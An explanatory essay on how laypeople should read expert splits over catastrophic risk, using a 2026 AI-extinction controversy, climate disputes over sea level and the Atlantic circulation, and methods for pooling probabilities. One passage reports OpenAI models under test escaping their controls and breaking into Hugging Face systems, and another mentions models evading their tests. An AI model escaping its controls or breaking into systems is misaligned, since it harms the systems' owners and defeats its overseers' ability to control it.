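# When a Minority of Experts Foresee Catastrophe: How the Public Should Read the Warning

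## What a split among experts is

Sometimes most of the people who study a danger think a disaster is unlikely, while a smaller group, the expert minority, rates the danger much higher. Such splits occur in climate science, public health, engineering and computing. People outside the field must then decide how seriously to take a warning that they cannot check and that most experts in the field disagree with.

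In September 2026 a very large audience faced this problem at once. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the thread's views at over 110 million that week. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the figure had reached 169 million by September 13, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

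Coxon's complaint was narrower than most summaries of it. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Within hours he replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Other researchers joined in, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine of the warnings under a headline about experts "Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon".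 But Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote one of them, had said that he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's reply for a communications gaffe, and many others for fear marketing by a company weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Outside the laboratories it increasingly sounded like a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Coxon had denied in the thread that this was a marketing stunt, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. That counts against the idea that he was selling anything. It does less to clear the companies, because a sincere warning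 can still help a seller. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a technology that seems able to end civilisation will also seem able to handle office email.

### Experts on something that has never happened

Hardly anyone who read Hubinger's 10% figure could test it. They had to take his word for it, which philosophers call relying on testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should weigh testimony when experts contradict each other and the listener lacks the training to judge between them. With surgeons or bridge builders, the listener can check whether patients recover and bridges stand. Human extinction offers no such record. On one common account, an expert has a large store of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, and it is hard to say what those beliefs would be here. The engineer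 Gold (2026) made this complaint about Hubinger's figure in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that people hear an expert estimate even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

Working at an AI company can show someone what colleagues think, but it gives no special knowledge of how a machine would kill every human being, a subject closer to the study of war. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) draws this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, where he writes that Coxon is in a position to testify to what people inside the two companies think, and that Hubinger's reply corroborated him. People usually assume that the builders know best. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on this assumption when he said that "the very people building this technology" admit the threat,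 as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, was dismayed at how few journalists questioned it.

Specialists from neighbouring fields also read the same events differently. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. To Coxon and Hubinger, such break-ins look like early signs of a larger disaster. The security specialists interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) saw mostly a faster version of a problem their profession has fought for decades. One of them, Artem Dinaburg, declined to predict the future and granted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

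*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society at all, a question that comes before whether it would kill us. It argues that this dispute depends on assumptions that technical training does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, who attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". From this it concludes that the debate needs a wider idea of expertise. That seems right, though it does not make everyone equally expert, since someone who has watched models evade their tests knows something relevant that a historian of technology does not.

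Any count of experts is uncertain if it is unclear who belongs to the group. According to Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, good practice in collecting expert judgements starts with choosing people from several disciplines under explicit criteria. The people heard in September 2026 were instead those who decided to post. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, guessed that a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. Only surveys can show how many AI researchers in general share them.

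### Three panels with the same average

"Ten per cent" can describe several different states of expert opinion. Suppose a town of 10,000 people lies below an old dam, and 100 engineers report on whether the dam will burst this winter. The engineers might form any of these panels.

| Panel | What the engineers say | Average | Median | Think a burst more likely than not | Put the chance at 10% or more |
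|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 10 are certain of a burst, 90 rule it out | 10% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Unanimous | all 100 say 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| Mixed | 20 say 50%, 80 say zero | 10% | 0% | 0 | 20 |

The average is the sum of the 100 answers divided by 100. The median is the middle answer when they are ordered from lowest to highest. It gives the town a typical engineer's view, and a minority's extreme answers barely move it. If the ten engineers who are certain on the all-or-nothing panel all dropped to 20%, the median would stay at zero while the average fell from 10% to 2%.

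A journalist could write very different but accurate headlines about these panels. "Nine in ten engineers say dam will hold" fits the all-or-nothing panel, and "One engineer in five gives dam even odds" fits the mixed one. Both "Every engineer sees one-in-ten risk of collapse" and "No engineer expects collapse" fit the unanimous panel.

The all-or-nothing panel has a headcount split, in which experts answer yes or no and one can count the people on each side. One side must be wrong, and the town would do best to find out what evidence the ten have, or think they have, that the ninety lack. The mixed panel has a probability split, in which experts give different probabilities for the same event. A burst would refute the eighty who said zero, but a quiet winter would be consistent with both their estimate and the even odds given by the other twenty. The unanimous panel has no split. All the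 engineers give the same probability that the dam will burst, and polling more of them would probably produce the same figure, so a better estimate would require new evidence, such as samples drilled from the concrete.

People in the September 2026 dispute confused these things. Hubinger's "more than 10%" was his own probability of extinction, not the share of experts who expect it or an average of several people's answers. Lambert's "substantial group" refers to a number of people. Lambert himself thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he considers AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, well worth debating.

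The public estimates of individual researchers look like a wide probability split. Such an estimate is called p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures that run from the 99.99% of Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 10% to 25% fall in between. Some of that spread arises because the speakers are not all estimating the same event. Some mean the death of every human being, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Amodei's 25% referred to things going "really, really badly", which covers much more than Hubinger's figure does. Much real disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition.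 *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper urging a leading AI conference to broker agreement, concedes that experts disagree immensely, even about AI's present state.

### Why an unlikely disaster can be worth acting on

On the unanimous panel, all 100 engineers would bet that the dam will hold, but none of them should want to sleep below it. Whether to act depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. The expected loss combines the two by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. A 10% chance of losing 10,000 people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and the town may decide that avoiding it is worth a season without a reservoir. Homeowners reason the same way when they insure against a fire that nearly all of them expect never to have. A danger can therefore deserve a costly response even when most experts think it will not happen.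 A low-probability, high-stakes risk is a danger that most judges think unlikely and that would do enormous or irreversible harm.

Multiplying a probability by a loss becomes an unreliable guide when the possible loss is everybody. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety in 2026, saying that he was no expert and did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1% (he means a tenth of a percentage point), the expected saving would be over eight million lives. The arithmetic is correct, since there are more than eight billion people. But the result depends on whether mathematicians could achieve that reduction, and with a loss of that size almost any guess above zero produces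 a vast answer, so the quality of the guess matters a great deal.

Forecasters are usually judged by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on about a tenth of the days for which a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that figure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the idea to pundits by making them define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

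Forecasts of catastrophe can be partly tested by checking the same forecasters on smaller harms. Tetlock is involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. For the largest loss, they give less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Accuracy on the smaller losses would be evidence of the forecasters' skill, but 800 million deaths is far beyond a thousand, and experts disagree about harms on that scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, disagreement about severity was widest at the extremes. The researchers warned that personal estimates are especially hard to calibrate for dangers such as misalignment, which have no historical frequency.

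Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that the probabilities most people meet, such as rain forecasts or surgery odds, come from well-understood procedures, so people assume that an expert's estimate of extinction risk does too. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that "10%" sounds scientific for the same reason. Hinton, who called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The same objection applies to experts who say zero. They have no record of predicting extinctions either, and they are claiming far more confidence than those who say 10%.

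### Five ways to read a split

Outsiders get five kinds of advice about such a disagreement. Some people tell them to follow the majority, because the larger camp of specialists is usually the safer guide. Others would average all the probabilities, including the minority's, and weigh the result against the size of the harm. Supporters of precaution hold that a credible warning of grave or irreversible damage justifies protective steps before anyone has proved it. Sceptics discount the warning because, they say, its numbers rest on no data and people benefit from raising alarm. Others look beyond the numbers and ask what the people giving the warning know, what they stand to gain and how their earlier predictions turned out.

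Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much safety is worth, but a good part is about facts. Following the majority is sound only if the experts surveyed resemble the whole field and understood the question in the same way. Averaging their estimates also requires that the numbers reflect knowledge as well as mood. Whether precaution is wise or wasteful depends on how often past warnings of disaster proved right, and on how the harm from false alarms compares with the harm from ignoring sound warnings. The same record bears on the sceptics' view that alarms of this kind mostly come to nothing. The public may also see only one account of a panel, such as "nine experts warn" or "most experts disagree", when both describe the same panel.

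## Following the majority

Someone who cannot judge the evidence can still find out what most experts think. If ninety out of a hundred engineers say a dam will hold, the simplest policy is to believe them, and following the majority works well on most questions. Nearly every large field has members who reject what their colleagues accept, and they are usually wrong. An outsider who habitually sided with them would have kept doubting for decades that smoking causes lung cancer.

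### Why many heads beat one

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave a mathematical argument for following the majority. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

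Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time. A majority of three experts is then right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the less likely the wrong side is to come up more often. This result is useful to outsiders because they do not need to know which expert is best.

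Real experts also argue with each other before they agree, which Condorcet's voters need not do. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* reports three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller set for treating agreement as a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence point the same way, and the people who agree come from varied social backgrounds. The finding that humans are warming the planet meets the second condition well. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, recalls that by 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded that there was strong evidence of human influence on the climate. A reader who followed the majority then would have been right years before most newspapers were.

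### Doubt for sale

Another argument for following the majority is that it can help protect the public from manufactured doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how American tobacco companies fought the evidence on smoking. The companies didn't have to win the scientific argument, only to keep it looking open. In 1969 an executive at one of them wrote that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway found the same few physicists, among them Frederick Seitz and S. Fred Singer, in the disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In 2008 Singer produced a climate assessment under the name NIPCC, one letter different from the IPCC, the UN climate panel whose assessments it was meant to rival. Mann and Schmidt (2008), in *Not the IPCC ("NIPCC") Report*, called it dishonest and pointed out that the Heartland Institute,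 a free-market think tank, had paid for it. Both are climate scientists whose field Singer was attacking, so they were hardly neutral, but the funding is a fact that readers can consider when judging the report.

Manufactured doubt of this kind works on people who treat any disagreement among experts as a reason to wait, and news coverage that gives both sides equal room can strengthen it. Asking how many experts are on each side is an easy defence. People tend to get the proportions wrong. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people in 2017, including 457 climate scientists, and found that educated non-experts perceived more disagreement among climate scientists about climate change than the scientists themselves did.

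Philosophers disagree about when dissent does harm. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that it can damage research as well as policy, since scientists who face a stream of bad-faith objections lose time answering them and may grow timid. They held that dissent is harmful when four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the disputed finding would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks the field's accepted standards, it shifts risk from producers to the public, and the producers and the public are largely different people. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, whose book *The Fight Against Doubt* came out in 2018, replied that nobody can apply such tests reliably. Experts disagree about what the standards are and who has broken them, and a label meant for hired sceptics would also be applied to honest critics, whom science needs. They thought that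 distrust of scientists and disagreement about goals stall policy more often than dissent does. Their objection is strong against anyone who wants to silence dissenters, but weaker against a newspaper reader deciding how much weight to give a sponsored report, because a mistake by that reader silences nobody.

Supporters of the protective argument seldom mention that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions describe only dissenters who play a danger down. If an expert minority that warns of catastrophe is wrong, the cost falls on whoever pays for needless precautions, often the producers. The case against the tobacco industry's physicists is therefore no reason to ignore people like John Mercer, a glaciologist who suggested in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who was worried about the same ice, remembered that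 colleagues who called Mercer alarmist "were treated as being more authoritative", and he suspected that caution also helped scientists win research funding. That is one man's impression, but it fits Beebe and colleagues' finding that climate scientists were readier than astrophysicists to doubt that a dissenter in their field was as well informed as they were. The researchers thought this unsurprising, given how many pundits pose as climate experts. Their question did not distinguish dissenters who think the danger smaller from those who think it greater, so hired sceptics may have made climate scientists more doubtful of both.

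### Experts who err together

Condorcet's 98% depends on the experts judging independently. If all 101 experts rely on one computer model that is right 60% of the time, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the majority will be right 60% of the time, as often as one expert alone.

Most fields probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time, and each expert judges correctly 70% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it misleads. Each expert is then right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). A majority of 101 experts will nearly always follow the evidence, so it will be right about 75% of the time, and adding a thousand more experts would not improve that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that a very large group can be only as reliable as the evidence available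 to it. Secret ballots do not help, because experts who have never met may still have learned from the same textbooks and use the same methods, which is enough to correlate their mistakes.

Anyone who treats a lopsided vote among experts as near proof is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the experts reached their views independently. If the hundred engineers at the dam were independent, and each had a 60% chance of being right whatever the truth, a vote of ninety to ten would turn even odds into odds of more than a hundred trillion to one in favour of the majority, which is too extreme to be credible.

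The theorem's other premise is that each expert is competent, meaning right more often than not. When this premise fails, adding experts makes the majority less reliable. If each of 101 independent experts is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Experts who are right about most things can still be wrong about most cases of a particular kind, as a good judge may be in trials where the witnesses are plausible liars. Unprecedented events could well be such cases, because in the historical record a failure that has not happened yet looks the same as one that cannot happen. Dietrich (2008) showed that Condorcet's two premises are hard to justify together. Across all the questions that experts face, they are plausibly competent, but their errors share causes. Holding those causes fixed makes the errors independent, but in some of the resulting cases everybody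 is misled, so the competence premise fails.

From 1974, scientists projected the depletion of the ozone layer with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers discounted a further set of reactions, and nearly all the models left them out. In 1985, scientists reported large seasonal losses over Antarctica, which the discounted reactions turned out to explain. Some scientists had worried about these reactions, but the official assessments played the uncertainty down. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) used this history in *The Limits of Consensus* as a warning about climate science. They picked it because the majority had been wrong, so it shows how a field can miss something but not how often that happens.

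### A vote on a different question

Even a competent and independent majority may not answer the question the town asked. All 100 engineers on the unanimous panel would vote that the dam will hold, and the people downstream would not learn from that vote that there is a 10% chance of a burst.

Rewording the ballot to ask "Is the risk small enough to live with?" does not solve the problem. Condorcet's theorem needs a correct answer that exists before anybody votes, and here the right answer depends on what the reservoir is worth and how much danger the residents will accept. Engineers have no special authority on either. Experts who split over a probability may largely agree about what will probably happen and still seriously disagree about the small chance that it will not. Two disputes in climate science show this among real experts.

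### The ice that the 2007 range left out

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It excluded rapid ice loss, which had already been observed but which the models of the day could not represent. Early in 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then discharged ice into the ocean faster.

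Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that the IPCC's published numbers for sea-level rise gave readers the wrong impression. The top of the range was lower than in the previous report, and the uncertainty was narrower, although observations were giving more cause for concern about the ice. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The previous summary for policymakers had estimated how much that ice might add after 2100, but the new one did not mention it. In extracts that Grist printed, they blamed the drive for consensus. The IPCC's authors could agree on what their models captured, so that became the headline number. The critics thought the IPCC could have interviewed specialists about the rest.

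In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), IPCC scientists Susan Solomon, Richard Alley and three colleagues accused the critics of "several misleading statements" and pointed to the passages in the summary that mentioned a larger contribution from ice. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that readers notice a number in a table and skip the words that qualify it. People were already quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without qualification.

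Both sides had a point about the text, but the critics were right about how people used it. Later evidence also favored the critics. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, reported that a new study and the IPCC's own update both implied that the earlier projections had been too low, though nobody will know the true figure for 2100 for a long time. Counting the experts on each side would not have helped a reader in 2007, because Solomon's side and Oppenheimer's agreed that rapid ice loss was possible and that the models missed it. They disagreed about what a consensus report should print when its writers know that something is missing but cannot agree how large it is.

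### Whether the Atlantic circulation could collapse

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. If it collapsed, the cooling would probably be worst in Iceland, Scandinavia and the British Isles. For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 leading climate scientists individually in 2004, for five to seven hours each. They asked how likely a given amount of warming was to cause a collapse by 2100 or make one unavoidable.

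Three of the twelve experts said a collapse was impossible this century, eight gave it some chance, and one did not answer. For 4 °C of warming, three put the probability at 40% or more. For 6 °C, four put it at 50% or more, and two of them put it at 90%. A yes-or-no poll would have found a majority expecting no collapse even at 6 °C, though more than a third of those who answered thought it at least as likely as not. Zickfeld and colleagues warned readers against treating the answers as votes, since "one of the outliers among the respondents may be correct".

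In its latest assessment, the IPCC has medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) will not collapse abruptly before 2100. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026), none of the models behind that assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the IPCC had lowered its confidence from "high". In the *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers* (October 2024), 44 scientists wrote that medium confidence is not reassuring, that recent studies suggested the IPCC had underestimated the risk, and that the circulation might pass a point of no return within a few decades. They asked the ministers to assess the danger and press for faster emissions cuts. The letter helped prompt a later report on the subject from the ministers' organisation, according to Arctic Centre's *Nordic report on the impacts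 of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation*.

The letter's signatories correctly quoted the IPCC's "medium confidence", which grades the strength of evidence and agreement behind a statement and is not a probability. But they then argued for action "even with a medium likelihood of occurrence", which is a different and much more alarming claim. The 44 signatures also don't show whether the signatories are a minority, because nobody invited those who disagreed to sign.

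Both sides can cite later research. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) used 34 climate models to simulate the circulation under extreme warming and large inflows of fresh water. It weakened, but in every model Southern Ocean winds kept some of it going. "Unlikely isn't impossible," Baker told Scientific American, though he was confident in the result. Many newspapers reported it as good news. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, Rahmstorf (2025), who had signed the letter, objected that the same models had behaved the same way before. Earlier authors had used the word "collapse" even when a weak, wind-driven flow remained, and Baker's team did not. Rahmstorf added that the damage to the climate would be the same under either name. Seven weeks after publication, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained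 in *Author Correction* that the collapse they had called unlikely this century meant a flow below six million cubic metres of water per second. Zickfeld and colleagues had defined it as a 90% reduction. Experts who agree about what the ocean will do can therefore vote differently on whether a collapse is likely, because they define it differently.

Studies disagree about how much the AMOC will weaken. climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026) describes work by Portmann and colleagues, who gave more weight to models that match observations. They projected that the circulation would be 51% weaker (±8 points) by 2100 under intermediate emissions, compared with 32% (±37 points) in the unweighted models. A year earlier, another team that weighted the models differently had projected a decline of 18% to 43% across all emissions scenarios. Some journalists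 misreported Portmann's 51% weakening as a 50% chance of collapse, which is close to Rahmstorf's own estimate of the odds but did not come from the study.

Whether the circulation would tip, meaning that its decline would start to reinforce itself, depends on the model and the speed of warming. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that it stayed stable up to 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose slowly, but collapsed at about 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose faster. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, used a model in which the circulation weakened to levels that count as collapsed, but did so roughly in step with the warming and recovered promptly when the planet cooled.

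The best evidence of where the field as a whole stands comes from a June 2026 workshop at which 61 specialists from 11 countries tried to establish what they agreed on. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among them that human activity will weaken the circulation. They also agreed that about twenty years of direct measurements are too few to separate a human effect from natural swings. On that view, human activity cannot yet be identified as the cause of the two-decade decline that four arrays of instruments recorded, as reported in ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026). The participants also agreed that statistical early-warning signals are not yet fit for use on the real ocean. This weakens the letter's case that the risk has been underestimated, because three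 of the four studies it cited for that claim rely on such signals.

An outsider can follow the majority on the direction of change, and can reasonably discount the early-warning studies. But the specialists were split, with no majority, on whether the circulation will tip under realistic warming, which was the question the Nordic ministers most needed answered.

### Unlikely outcomes in a consensus report

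Defenders of consensus can reasonably reply to the sea-level story that a body such as the IPCC can report unlikely outcomes too. Its authors reach conclusions by argument rather than by voting. When they fail to agree, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, they use standard terms tied to scales of likelihood, may set out rival interpretations, and attach comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. The rules also allow formal minority reports on the summaries for policymakers, although Hulme notes that scientists and governments rarely use this option.

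The IPCC's practice on sea level has changed a good deal since 2007. Its 2021 report gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. This is close to what Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for. The IPCC also has a category for "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, and *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a 2025 review, places the collapse of the Atlantic circulation in it.

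The IPCC still attaches no probability to the two-metre rise. It marks the statement "low confidence", meaning that the evidence is thin. A coastal planner can learn from the report that such a rise is possible, but not whether the ice specialists who helped write it would put the chance at one in ten or one in a thousand, or how much they would disagree.

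## Averaging the estimates and weighing the stakes

Even if the coastal planner got a probability of a two-metre rise from every ice specialist, the planner would still have to turn those numbers into a decision about a sea wall. One common method is to average the probabilities, weighting each by the specialist's credibility, and multiply the average by the damage such a rise would do. By this method, a warning from a minority of experts can deserve a response even if it is probably wrong, as long as it has a fair chance of being right and the harm would be bad enough.

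### When a precaution pays

Suppose the town below the dam could empty the reservoir for the winter at a cost of $1 million. A burst would do $100 million of damage, but everyone would get out in time, so only money is at stake. If the chance of a burst is p, the expected loss from leaving the reservoir full is p × $100 million. Emptying it costs less than that whenever p is above 1%. This break-even probability, called the action threshold, equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A resident who is 95% sure that the dam will hold should therefore vote to empty the reservoir.

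The threshold rises if the precaution is less effective. If lowering the water would prevent only half of all bursts, it would save half as much on average, and the threshold would double to 2%. The threshold falls if a $100 million loss would ruin the town, because that loss would be more than 100 times as bad as losing $1 million. Homeowners buy insurance for the same reason, even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

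### Three numbers from one panel

Now suppose the 100 engineers disagree about the probability of a burst. Ten put it at 50%, and ninety put it at 0.1%. The town can combine their estimates in several ways.

The linear pool is the plain average of the probabilities, here (10 × 50% + 90 × 0.1%) / 100, or about 5.1%. The median, the middle answer, is 0.1%. To find the geometric mean of odds, one first divides each probability by the probability that the event does not happen, which turns 50% into odds of 1 to 1 and 0.1% into odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying all 100 odds together and taking the hundredth root gives odds of about 1 to 500, or a probability of 0.2%.

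| Rule | Pooled chance of a burst | Expected loss with a full reservoir | Empty it? | Engineers who must say 50% to pass the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | $0.1 million | No | 50 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.2% | $0.2 million | No | 34 |
| Linear pool | 5.1% | $5.1 million | Yes | 2 |

Every row uses the same engineers' opinions, but only the linear pool gives a probability high enough for the town to act. The last column shows how much the rules differ. If the rest of the panel stays at 0.1%, two alarmed engineers are enough to raise the linear pool above the threshold, while the median rises above it only if half the panel is alarmed.

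The median, as on the earlier panels, reflects only the typical engineer's view. The linear pool reflects how high the minority's estimate is but barely reflects how sure the majority is. If the ninety studied the dam again and lowered their figure from one in a thousand to one in a million, the linear pool would go from 5.1% to 5.0%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.2% to 0.0004%, because it treats each tenfold change in the odds as equally important. It gives the minority less influence than the linear pool does. If the ten instead raised their estimate from 50% to 90%, it would rise only from 0.2% to 0.25%.

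For many dangers the choice of rule makes no difference. If a burst would cost less than about 20 times as much as emptying the reservoir, even the linear pool is below the threshold for emptying it. If a burst would cost more than 1,000 times as much, even the median is above the threshold. The town's loss would be 100 times the cost of emptying, which is between these limits, so its decision depends on the rule it chooses.

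### Which rule is right

Philosophers and statisticians have tried to settle the matter by listing the properties a good pooling rule should have and working out which rules have them. Dietrich and List (2014) review the results in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pool meets two requirements: a unanimous panel's opinion becomes the group's opinion, and the group's probability for an event depends only on what the experts think about that event. Under the second requirement, adding hail to the list of possible outcomes cannot change the group's probability of snow unless the experts change their own probabilities of snow. Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, even if better experts receive larger weights. The weights must also be the same for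 every event, because giving a hydrologist extra weight on floods alone can produce group probabilities that do not sum to one.

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are pooled. If an inspector finds a pattern of seepage that is ten times as likely in a dam about to burst as in a sound one, the town could ask every engineer to revise their estimate and then pool the new figures, or it could pool the old figures and revise the result. The geometric mean of odds gives about 2% either way. The linear pool gives 10% if the engineers revise first and 35% if the town pools first, so someone could change the town's estimate by choosing when to release the seepage report.

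A defender of averaging can reasonably reply that the seepage is evidence about the engineers as well as the dam. The ten thought seepage far more likely than the ninety did, so they deserve more weight now that it has appeared. Raising their combined weight from 10% to about 38% makes both routes give 35%. The order doesn't matter as long as the town keeps revising how much it trusts each group.

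Neither kind of averaging suits experts who each know something the others do not. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, gives the example of two experts who both start at 10% and independently find evidence that raises their estimates to 25%. The essay puts the right combined estimate at 50%, higher than either expert's, because both pieces of evidence count. Dietrich and List favour multiplying probabilities in such cases, with a correction for what the experts believed at the start, and using the geometric mean when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. Experts on real panels usually share some of their information but not all of it.

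An example from the philosopher Toby Ord shows how badly any average can go wrong. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each puts the third player's chance of winning at 50%. Anyone holding the king would have said zero, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, yet any average of the two estimates is 50%. An outsider has to know how the experts reached their numbers, which is why Dietrich and List say that no rule for combining estimates fits every case. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise assess the rules by the goals each might serve, including practical ones.

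The case for the linear pool is strongest when one camp has roughly the right model of the danger, the other does not, and an outsider cannot tell which is which. The town then faces a 10% chance of living below a dam with a 50% chance of bursting, and a 90% chance of living below a safe one, so the average is the correct probability. LessWrong's essay makes this argument and adds that a single unreliable source can shift an average of odds without limit but can shift an average of probabilities only a little. A comment below the essay shows the linear pool's weakness with an example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth, who is bad at arithmetic, says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, and a person who trusted it would spend far too much on tickets.

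Forecasting research mostly favours the geometric mean. In 2014 Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the average and the median, and it did better still when the researchers moved the pooled odds further from even. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar, because averaging tends to spread forecasts out and make the pooled forecast less confident than the individual ones. On about 850 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the ranking was the same but the gaps were small. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the average 0.122. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving more weight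 to recent forecasts helped more than any change of pooling method.

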